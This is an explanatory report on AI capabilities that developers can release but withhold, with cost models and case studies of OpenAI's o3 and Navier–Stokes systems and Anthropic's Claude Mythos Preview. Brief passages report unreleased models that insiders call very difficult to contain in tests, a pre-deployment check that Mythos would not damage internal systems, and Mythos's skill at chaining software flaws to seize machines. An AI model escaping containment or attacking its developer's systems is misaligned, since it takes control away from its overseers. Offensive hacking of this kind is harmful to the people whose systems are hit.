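# AI capabilities that developers could release but hold back for cost, operational or reputational reasons

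## What counts as a capability held back

In September 2026 an AI model at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly ninety years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to an internal system that customers could not buy. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model available to customers, to put the finished proof into a form a computer can check.

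Gaps like this are common in the AI industry. A company trains a model, runs it on computers it owns or rents, and sells access through an app or a programming interface that other firms use to build products. Unless the company publishes the model for download, it decides which version customers can use, how long that version may work on a question and what tools it has. Meanwhile, its own staff can use something better. Delaney and Acharya (2025) report in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that companies usually have access to their models months before the public does. They note that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all tested and refined internally before release.

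A *withheld capability* is one that a developer has shown its system has and could offer to customers now, but doesn't. Because a company can describe almost any obstacle as an impossibility, "could" here means that nothing remains to be invented or repaired, which excludes unfinished work. If the only obstacles are computing costs, the burden of customer support or likely bad publicity, the capability counts as withheld.

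### Other things that go by the same name

In this report, an *overhang* is all the capabilities that developers are holding back at a given time. The industry mostly uses the word for something else. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines a "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. OpenAI estimated this gap by counting the text that its models write for themselves while working out an answer. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of this reasoning as the median user. Among paying business users active in a given month, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never tried a reasoning model. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, used the phrase in much the same way in a June 2026 talk, which Microsoft's *Five ways we're confusing AI capability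 and AI reality* summarises. Anthropic's related term, "deployment overhang", concerns how much independence people allow its systems.

Developers had already released all of these abilities, so they weren't holding them back, and the remedies are things like training and better menus. Menus can matter a lot. Before GPT-5 launched, people had to pick a reasoning model by hand. After the launch, the share of free users who used one on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, according to a figure from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Willison (2025) recorded.

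There is some doubt about how much unused ability exists. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that when a company that sells AI warns people to use more of it, the warning is also advertising. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't clearly fit what people want. OpenAI's measure can't settle this because it counts computation used rather than value received, and people with easy questions need less reasoning.

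Abilities that nobody has yet found in a model don't count as held back, because a company can't withhold an ability it doesn't know about. A model can often do more once someone finds a better prompt or gives it tools, and testers call the work of finding these abilities *elicitation*.

A feature that a company has announced but can't yet make work doesn't count as held back. The best-known case is Apple's voice assistant, Siri. Apple promised a smarter version in 2024, but a year later its software chief, Craig Federighi, said that the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar" (Fortune, 2025). That remark alone doesn't show whether Apple had a finished product, but later reports suggest that it had no reliable new Siri to release in 2025. Bloomberg's *Apple's Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) described new problems in testing in February 2026. That June,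 Mike Rockwell, by then in charge of Siri, told reporters that Apple had torn the assistant down and rebuilt it, according to *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (Christoffel, 2026).

The rebuilt assistant reached iPhones in September 2026, but not in the European Union (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026). In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and complained that regulators had rejected all its proposals for accommodating rival assistants. European Mac owners were still due to get the feature. Within a few months, the assistant had gone from unfinished to arguably withheld, depending on whether Apple could have shipped it on terms the regulators would accept.

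### A simple release rule

Why would a company leave a working feature on the shelf? A rough model of the decision is that it ships when

$$R > C + S + D,$$

where $R$ is the revenue it expects the feature to add, $C$ is the cost of running it, $S$ is the cost of operating and supporting it (staff, monitoring, complaints, repairs), and $D$ is the expected damage to the company's name, meaning the probability of an embarrassment times what the embarrassment would cost. Cost, operations and reputation are the three ordinary reasons for withholding.

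The rule counts only amounts that the release itself would add. The company can't recover what it has already spent on training, so a feature can be worth shipping even if the company loses money overall. Altman said in August 2025, in another remark that Willison recorded, that OpenAI would be "a very profitable company" without the cost of training.

Suppose a feature would bring in $10 million, cost $3 million to run and $2 million to support, and carry a 5% chance of a scandal worth $200 million. The expected damage is $10 million, which brings the total cost to $15 million, so the developer holds the feature back. Free computing or free support wouldn't change that decision, but removing the risk of scandal would. Reputation is therefore the *binding constraint*, the reason whose removal would by itself lead to release. If running the feature instead cost $12 million and the expected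 damage were also $12 million, removing only one of them wouldn't lead to release, so neither would be binding. The company could then truthfully give whichever reason sounded better, which makes even honest official explanations hard to use as evidence.

No firm calculates this exactly, and $D$ in particular is a guess. Rivalry also fits the calculation awkwardly, because helping competitors can be counted as lost future revenue, but not wanting to help them is a motive in its own right. Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would sell competitors a tool that speeds up its own research. Their example is "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data and keeps for its engineers.

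### How running a model costs money

Developers pay to train a model once, but they pay for *inference*, or running the trained model, every time it is used. A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and chips must do a new round of calculation for each token it writes. Larger models generally need more calculation per token, and longer answers need more tokens. Developers that sell to other businesses usually charge by the token and offer weaker models at lower prices. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presents two cheaper models alongside Astra, with "different balances of capability and cost".

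The cost of running a model rises quickly when it reasons at length before answering, and also when it makes many attempts and picks the best. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes a model that does both. It generates many ideas in parallel, compares and combines them, and gets extra time to think. BusinessGhana's *Google rolls out Gemini Deep Think AI* reports that this takes significantly more computation than following a single line of reasoning but tends to give better answers.

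The cost of answering a question is the number of tokens per attempt, times the number of attempts, times the price per token. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a plain reply of 500 tokens costs half a cent. If the model reasons for 50,000 tokens, the answer costs 50 cents, and a hundred such attempts run in parallel on the same question cost $50.

The Navier–Stokes proof is at the far end of this scale. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents (models with tools, acting over many steps) worked for 88 hours, at a computing cost in the millions of dollars. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, and each million dollars spent comes to a little over a dollar per agent-hour. Each agent-hour was probably quite cheap, and the total was high because there were so many of them.

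The price per token depends on the price of chip time, since chips cost money to buy and house even when idle. Serving many customers at once spreads that cost, though each may wait longer. This is why OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, about a chip the company designed for running models, reports both tokens per user and throughput per kilowatt. A better chip lowers $C$ without any change to the model.

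Monthly subscriptions make it harder to say what counts as held back, because the customer pays the same fee however much computation the answers take. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) equates a heavy user's sevenfold reasoning with sevenfold computing power, but heavy and lighter users pay the same on the $20-a-month plan. Developers usually respond by rationing use. Google sold Deep Think only to subscribers on its $250-a-month plan and limited them to a fixed number of prompts a day. Those subscribers got a faster, weaker version than the one Google had shown off, which could take hours over a problem and went to a small group of mathematicians and academics. The stronger version counts as withheld, because a few chosen testers aren't customers in the relevant sense.

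### Too expensive, or too few chips

People confuse cost with a shortage of capacity. Cost is the limit when buyers won't pay what the computation costs, whereas in a capacity shortage they might pay, but the chips are busy or haven't arrived. Sam Altman gave capacity as the reason in August 2025, when he told reporters that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

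OpenAI could in principle have ended the shortage by charging more, but a company with hundreds of millions of users on free or flat-rate plans is reluctant to do that. Every chip it gives to a new model must also come from the product people already use. So it delays the release or gives top-tier subscribers access first.

The distinction between cost and capacity matters most for timing, because a cost problem tends to fade gradually as chips and models become more efficient, while a capacity problem can end on the day a shipment of chips is installed. In a post reproduced on the forum SemiWiki, Altman said that OpenAI was "out of GPUs" (the chips that run most AI models), that tens of thousands more would arrive the following week, and that subscribers on the cheaper plan would get the new model then. Fortune (2023) had already described a leaked account in which Altman listed things OpenAI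 couldn't yet do for lack of chips.

### Danger as a fourth reason

A company may also hold a model back because customers could do harm with it or because the model itself is hard to control. This is a separate reason because the harm falls largely on outsiders. The release rule includes only the harm that affects the company through lawsuits, lost customers or bad press, so a company that cares about the rest has to add a term for it.

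When a developer holds back a model because it is dangerous, cost and reputation are usually reasons too. An incident that harms the public can also damage the developer's reputation, and safety filters and human monitors make a dangerous model more expensive to offer. Danger is also a more flattering reason to give than a shortage of chips. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones and very difficult to contain in tests. Some insiders were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, though an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "[k]eeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

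The Navier–Stokes model is probably one of these mixed cases. Price can't be the only reason it was held back, because the millions of dollars covered thousands of agents and a customer could have used just one. Limited capacity and danger are both plausible reasons, but an outsider can't tell which one kept it from release, or whether the model was ready for sale.

### How outsiders find out

Public demonstrations are the best evidence, particularly in mathematics, where others can check the result, but the developer chooses what to show. According to OpenAI, as quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the company tried its model on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, so one solved problem is little evidence of how often the system succeeds. It can also be unclear how much help the system had. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who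 had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on drafts the pair had typed into its coding tool. OpenAI has since said that their recent prompts could not have influenced the model.

Demonstrations can also lead people to underestimate what a developer has in house, because an apparent limit may be out of date within months. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, though it made a large advance on a related problem. According to Mills, by late November an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof.

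Leaks bypass the marketing department but are harder to interpret. Delaney and Acharya mention a US government employee who in July 2025 accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Many of these could have been variants or failed experiments, and the number alone doesn't show that any of them were better than what xAI was selling. Mills's sources presumably know more about model quality, but they are anonymous and many are alarmed, so the account may leave out people with a calmer view of the same models.

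Executives' statements deserve the most suspicion, because hinting at better models reassures investors and makes rivals look further behind. Altman's remark about capacity came at the same dinner where he predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, and claiming that only a lack of chips keeps better products from the public helps justify that spending. The incentive has hardly weakened. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*, relays a report that OpenAI's executives, worried about growth before a planned share sale, had told staff to make revenue their main goal. Still, a self-interested statement can be true. Altman also told his guests that investors were overexcited about AI, which a pure sales pitch would be unlikely to include. There was also separate evidence for at least one stronger model. The news site Maginative quotes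 an earlier OpenAI post about an experimental system that had reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad. The company did not plan to release that level of mathematical ability for several months.

A later release can confirm such claims and gives a rough date by which the capability must have existed. It doesn't reliably show how long the company withheld the capability, because some of the time before release goes to testing and fixes. The released product may also differ from what the company demonstrated. For example, OpenAI demonstrated a model called o3-preview and later released a different model as o3.

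## Heavy search: OpenAI's o3 and the mathematics olympiad models

One outside group tested, on the same puzzles, both o3-preview and the o3 that customers got, which makes the difference between them unusually easy to study. The preview did far better, and it could also use much more computation.

### How computation buys accuracy

A model can use more computation on a question by reasoning for longer, writing out intermediate steps, checking them and going back when something doesn't fit. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) mentions a puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which searches more heavily, used 138,000 tokens on the same puzzle, over 1,400 times as many.

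A model can also make many attempts at once. That raises the chance that at least one is right, but the system then has to identify it. It can take the most common answer, which works unless the model tends to repeat the same mistake. It can have another model grade the attempts, though the grader may also be wrong, especially on unfamiliar problems. The right answer is easier to identify in mathematics and programming, because software can check a formal proof or run code. A system like Deep Think can also combine attempts.

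Extra computation only helps a model that can use it. The nonprofit ARC Prize argued in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that no amount of extra computation would have got o3-preview's results out of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Even in models trained to reason at length, the gains usually flatten as thinking time rises, according to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

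### The two versions of o3

ARC Prize runs a series of puzzle tests, of which ARC-AGI-1 is the oldest. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried one private set scored 97% and 98%. Language models had done very badly, with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for most of 2024, scoring 5%.

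In December 2024, ARC Prize tested o3-preview on 100 puzzles that it had kept off the internet. With 6 attempts per puzzle, the model scored 75.7% and cost about $26 a puzzle. OpenAI also asked for a run with 1,024 attempts per puzzle, which used 172 times the computation. In that run the model scored 87.5% and cost about $4,560 a puzzle.

Dividing the tokens in each run by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both cases. The expensive run therefore made more attempts of about the same length, which gave the system more answers to choose from.

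The larger run cut the error rate roughly in half, solving about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or around $38,000 for each additional puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. On a separate public set of 400 puzzles, the model still failed about 9% even with 1,024 attempts, including some that people find straightforward.

These dollar figures are estimates based on retail prices. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of o3-pro, a later product that cost $80 per million tokens. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum comment, uses a different price list and puts the smaller run at $200 a puzzle, nearly eight times ARC Prize's estimate. Neither figure shows what the computation cost OpenAI.

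OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the same set at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The medium run returned no answer for seven puzzles, which counted as wrong, but it would have reached only 60% even if it had solved them all. At high effort, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but the first answers to come back were mostly for the easy puzzles, so ARC Prize left that run off its leaderboard.

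A smaller computing budget probably contributed to the drop from 87.5% to 53%. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released version didn't offer as much computation as o3-preview had used. But OpenAI had also made other changes. The released o3 was a different model that could take in images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. The preview had also been trained on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. OpenAI said it hadn't trained the released model on them directly, though that model's training data may have included some of them from the web.

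The preview's cheaper run is further evidence that budget doesn't explain the whole gap between the preview and the released model. That run made only 6 attempts per puzzle, rather than 1,024, and still beat the released model's medium setting by more than 20 points.

o3's scores dropped similarly in mathematics. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports that the released o3 answered about 10% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, in an independent test. OpenAI had announced over 25% in December 2024. Training on grid puzzles probably doesn't explain the difference, but either a different model or a smaller compute budget could. Outsiders can't test which by running both models at both budgets, because OpenAI never sold the December model.

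OpenAI withheld the 1,024-attempt setting, but this was fairly harmless because almost nobody would pay $4,560 to solve a puzzle that a person solves for $5.

Developers can only partly withhold heavy search. Once a model is sold through a programming interface, customers can send it the same question a thousand times and pick the best answer themselves. A company called Poetiq instead built software that has Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly criticise and improve its answers. Chollet and colleagues verified that this raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, from 31% at $0.81 per puzzle to 54% at $31 per puzzle. Google's own heavy-search mode scored 45.1%, according to *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025). But customers can't recreate a better underlying model or the training that makes long reasoning effective.

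### Gold in the laboratory, bronze in the app

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Both models got full marks on five of the six problems and nothing on the sixth, scoring 35 out of 42 points (83%). Only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*.

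OpenAI's entry was a general-purpose reasoning model that used a lot of computation while answering, according to The Decoder. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced the result in a thread that Willison quotes, calling the system "an experimental research model", separate from GPT-5, which was about to come out. Wei gave no reason for the planned wait of several months, so unfinished work may have been as much a reason as cost.

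Google was more open about what it was keeping back. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had given its model extra training on multi-step problems, a collection of good solutions to study and some general tips on olympiad questions. It promised a version to trusted testers first and then to subscribers. In Google's own tests, the subscriber version scored 61% on the same olympiad problems, enough for a bronze medal. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product lead quoted by VentureBeat, described that version as "faster and more optimized for daily use".

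Speed is a plausible reason for keeping the gold-medal version from subscribers. The model takes hours over a problem, and most subscribers wouldn't have wanted to wait that long in a chat app, even if the computation had been free.

The medal colours may exaggerate how much subscribers missed. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a Google-funded test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that the 2025 exam had five fairly manageable problems and one extremely hard one, so scores below 83% don't reveal much. The ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored 32% when it could pick the best of 32 attempts. Epoch AI also gave the bronze version two harder problems from the 2024 olympiad, ten times each, and it never solved either. Nobody ran the same test on the gold version, so the size of the gap is unknown.

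Google offered the bronze version only in its app, so Epoch AI had to enter its questions by hand. This also meant customers couldn't easily build a stronger system on top of the model, as Poetiq later did with Gemini 3 Pro.

Google's delay seems to have lasted about four and a half months. On 4 December 2025 the company began selling Gemini 3 Deep Think, which Doshi described as building on the gold-medal versions. Because this successor was built on a newer model, the date only roughly marks when the ability reached customers. The July system may never have gone on sale.

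Less than a month after the olympiad result, Altman said that OpenAI had better models it lacked the capacity to offer. He didn't say which models he meant, though the olympiad model is an obvious candidate. The claim is plausible for any model that searches heavily. Roytburg reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time. If 1% of them had each asked one question a week at the per-question cost of o3-preview's cheaper setting, the computation would have cost about $180 million a week at retail prices.

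### How fast the price falls

The cost per puzzle soon fell far below $4,560. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 a puzzle. ARC Prize, in a post quoted by Willison, called this a roughly 390-fold improvement in efficiency in one year.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better for less than a tenth of that price. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 91.5% at $0.91 a puzzle and 92.0% at $1.04. The model's cheapest setting scored 88.0% at $0.67, slightly better than o3-preview's larger run at about 1/6,800 of the price. By November 2026, several companies had models that scored 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

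Prices fall this quickly because the effects of several improvements multiply. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the main ones. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, which makes each token cheaper. They also teach models to reason more concisely, so an answer takes fewer tokens. The software that runs the models gets more efficient, and each generation of chips does more calculation per dollar.

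But the 390-fold fall is probably a poor guide to other cases. The starting price was artificially high because OpenAI was giving a demonstration and used close to the maximum resources. Most of that money went on the last dozen puzzles, which a better model can solve without brute-force search. ARC-AGI-1 was also a famous test by then, so developers had good reason to train for it. Chollet and colleagues warn that a model's score now depends partly on how much its training has covered this type of puzzle.

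At a lower score, the cost fell much less. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro could get 75% for $0.49 a puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)*. About the same score had cost o3-preview $26 a puzzle, so the cost fell roughly fiftyfold in eleven months.

Broader price series show slower but widely varying declines. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of six tests found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching the original GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The analysis compared prices per token, so a model could look cheap even if it wrote ten times as much to reach the same answer.

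Epoch AI acknowledged this weakness in February 2026 and gave a rougher estimate of 5 to 10 times a year. One of its examples accounts for the length of answers: a small OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to get 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to about five a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a separate study of prices and test scores, also gives an estimate of 5 to 10 times a year.

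Five to ten seems the safest assumption for a capability picked at random. It could still be too high, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on tests than in real use. Epoch AI itself raises this problem, and adds that models below a certain size may be unable to do complicated work.

Even so, the best available model does not necessarily get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* also finds that running frontier models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, as the models grew and reasoned for longer. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices for budget models halved about every 13 months, while those for flagship models showed almost no steady decline. Du attributes the flagship result to the high prices charged for reasoning models.

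These two trends explain most of a disagreement between Epoch AI and the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argued that the cost of long reasoning will last, because developers pay it again on every use. Epoch AI replied that the cost of any given ability soon falls sharply. Both can be right, because developers keep moving on to harder problems. As withheld capabilities become affordable, developers withhold new ones that cost as much as the old ones once did.

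### How long a cost delay lasts

If cost is the only thing in the way of a release, the length of the delay is easy to estimate. Let $c$ be the present cost of the capability, $w$ what buyers will pay for it, and $k$ the factor by which the cost falls each year. After $t$ years the cost is $c/k^t$. Setting this equal to $w$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{\ln(c/w)}{\ln k}.$$

For o3-preview's larger run, $c$ is $4,560. If a buyer will pay what a person charges, $w$ is $5, so the cost has to fall by a factor of 912. The table shows how long this buyer, and one who will pay $500, would have to wait at different rates of cost decline.

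| Yearly fall ($k$) | Where the rate comes from | Until it costs $500 | Until it costs $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Epoch AI, low estimate | 1.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI, high estimate | 1.0 year | 3.0 years |
| 40 | Epoch AI, science questions | 0.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 390 | ARC Prize, this same case | 0.4 years | 1.1 years |

The last row is circular if read as a prediction, because the rate of 390 comes from the same price drop. The 2026 figures are a fairer check. A forecaster who assumed in December 2025 that the rate would continue would have expected o3-preview's score to cost $0.67 by about mid-June 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 had reached that score at that price by then. On this test, at least, the very fast decline lasted longer than a year.

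A forecast made in December 2024 using the more cautious rate of 10 would have put the $5 puzzle at the end of 2027, at least a year and a half too late. Even a sensible rate from a broad price series can therefore be badly wrong for a single capability.

The wait grows only with the logarithm of the starting cost, so an error in that cost has a limited effect. If o3-preview cost eight times as much as ARC Prize's figure, the wait for the cost to fall to $5 would grow by about eleven months at $k = 10$ and by only four months at $k = 390$. An error in $k$ matters far more, and $k$ is the hardest of the three quantities to know in advance.

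The amount buyers will pay also matters, and it varies enormously. A company might pay $500 for the answer to a stubborn engineering problem, though nobody would pay that for the answer to a grid puzzle. This is a good reason for developers to sell heavy search first as an expensive extra for a few customers, as Google did with Deep Think. The formula also covers only price, so it can't be used to predict when a developer will have enough chips, or whether it will want to release the capability once it's affordable.

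### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

By late 2026 developers were spending their largest search budgets on much harder problems. ARC-AGI-3, the newest of ARC Prize's tests, has the model play a small game without being told the rules. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports a score of 99.9% for $19,000 with one setup and 62.7% for $26,000 with another, so the software around the model mattered more than the amount spent.

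The Navier–Stokes run used about 130 billion output tokens, according to OpenAI, or about 23 times as many as o3-preview's larger run had used on all 100 puzzles. The search was also more organised. The 1,024 attempts at a grid puzzle were separate, whereas the roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem sent each other 2.7 million messages. The agents could also run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

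OpenAI's staff steered the search. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. When a smaller team of agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from the other Millennium Prize problems and gave them that solution to work from.

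The reported cost of millions of dollars is consistent with retail prices. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the price of GPT-6 Astra, its best model on sale at the time. About $6.5 million of that would be for Navier–Stokes. Both figures exclude the cost of the text the agents read, and the internal model may cost more or less to run than Astra.

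OpenAI wasn't selling the model in September 2026, but it's debatable whether this counts as withholding in the strict sense. OpenAI had started training the model only on 28 August, was still training it during the run, and switched the agents to a newer version partway through. A model in that state is closer to unfinished work than to a finished product.

A rich customer could have tried to buy a run of the same size on Astra, if OpenAI had been willing to set aside enough chips. Nobody knows whether Astra would have found the proof. The nearest comparison is with the mathematicians Buckmaster and Alpöge, who spent almost a year on the Euler problem and used Claude and Codex heavily, according to Willison. They solved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI acknowledged that they did so first. So two experts could make substantial progress with much less computation,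 although Alpöge may have had access to better tools at Anthropic than an ordinary customer would.

The headline figure probably overstates how much of an obstacle money was. Nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents took about 50 hours to solve a version of the Euler problem with no outside force. If they wrote at the same pace as the agents on Navier–Stokes, their output would have cost around $37,000 at Astra's price. Many companies and university departments could afford that for a major result, so for a search of this size, lack of access to the unreleased model was a bigger barrier than cost.

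By mid-November OpenAI was selling a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which may or may not be as good as the one that found the proof. Even if it is, a full search the size of the Navier–Stokes one makes little sense as a way to win prize money. Trying all the problems would cost about $15 million at retail prices, and the prize is $1 million. If the cost falls tenfold a year, it would match the prize in around 14 months. OpenAI didn't intend to claim the prize and said it wanted to show how fast its models were improving. A developer gets publicity as well as the result from such a search, and it pays its own costs instead of retail prices, so it can have good reason to run searches that no customer would buy.

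## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld for disputed reasons

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, saying that the model was too good at breaking into computers. Sceptics suspected that the real reason was a shortage of chips. There is evidence for both explanations, some of it from a document that Anthropic never meant to publish.

### From the leak to the limited launch

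In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally left nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. One was a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos, which belonged to a new tier above Opus, until then the company's largest and most expensive line. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports two reasons for caution from the draft. The model was expensive to run, and hackers could use it for large-scale attacks, so Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start.

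According to the passage The Information quoted, Mythos was "very expensive" to serve and would be very expensive for customers, and Anthropic would have to make it "much more efficient before any general release."

Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February, according to the *System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the announcement. Before giving staff wide access, the company spent 24 hours checking that the model wouldn't damage its internal systems, which it hadn't done with any earlier model.

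In the system card, Anthropic gave the "large increase in capabilities" as its reason for not making the model generally available. It said the decision was "largely" due to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The word "largely" allows for other reasons, but Anthropic didn't name any.

Instead, Anthropic gave the model to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 more organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised to cover up to $100 million of their usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (text the model reads) and $125 per million output tokens (text it writes).

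Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but it wanted to sell models of the same class once it had built filters to block their most dangerous outputs. The announcement did not include the draft's condition about efficiency.

### The case that Anthropic lacked the chips

The leaked draft is the best evidence that computing costs contributed to the decision to withhold the model. Anthropic wrote it before the public argument about its motives began, and had no obvious reason to invent a cost problem. Still, the draft may not reflect Anthropic's final decision, and the company could have passed high running costs on to customers.

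Anthropic was also showing signs of a chip shortage. Its annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026. The Information reported that Claude's reliability had slipped because the company's servers couldn't keep up with demand. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic was holding Mythos back until it could serve the model reliably. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported that by May people across the industry were talking about the company's reliability problems, and that some outside analysts doubted Mythos was as fearsome as billed.

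The $100 million in free usage doesn't rule out a shortage, because a company could easily spare that much computing and still be unable to serve all its customers. At the partner price, $100 million would buy at most 800 billion output tokens, about six times what OpenAI's agents wrote while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. But it was also only about half a percent of a year's sales at Anthropic's rate at the time.

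The White House raised the same worry at the end of April, when it opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organisations that already had access. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic could serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency was already a user. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among the officials who thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors.

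An Anthropic spokesperson disagreed, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). But both the objection and the denial were about whether to admit 70 more companies. Anthropic could have had enough chips for 120 organisations but far too few for a general release to the hundreds of millions of people who use its products.

The White House's objection didn't last. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June, after several weeks of talks with the government and others, that about 150 more organisations would get access. That was more than twice the number the White House had opposed five weeks earlier. Either Anthropic had found more computing power by then or officials had overestimated the problem.

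OpenAI promoted the capacity explanation, and it had an interest in doing so. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) describes a note that OpenAI sent to investors shortly after the Mythos announcement. According to Quartz (2026), the note cited the analyst Ben Thompson, who had suggested that a computing shortage might have pushed Anthropic into releasing Mythos only through partners. In a later memo reported by The Decoder, an OpenAI executive, Dresser, accused Anthropic of a "strategic mistake" in failing to secure enough computing.

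The two companies compete for the same customers and investors. OpenAI had also been criticised for spending too much on data centres, so it suited the company to argue that a rival that had spent more cautiously was short of computing capacity. That is a good reason to discount OpenAI's confidence, though Thompson had made the argument independently. When reporters asked Anthropic to respond, it referred them to a remark by its finance chief, Krishna Rao, about making its largest computing commitment yet "to keep pace with this unprecedented growth". The remark suggests that chips were scarce, but it isn't an admission that Anthropic withheld Mythos for that reason.

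### The case that the model was too dangerous

Mythos Preview was good at hacking. Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine.

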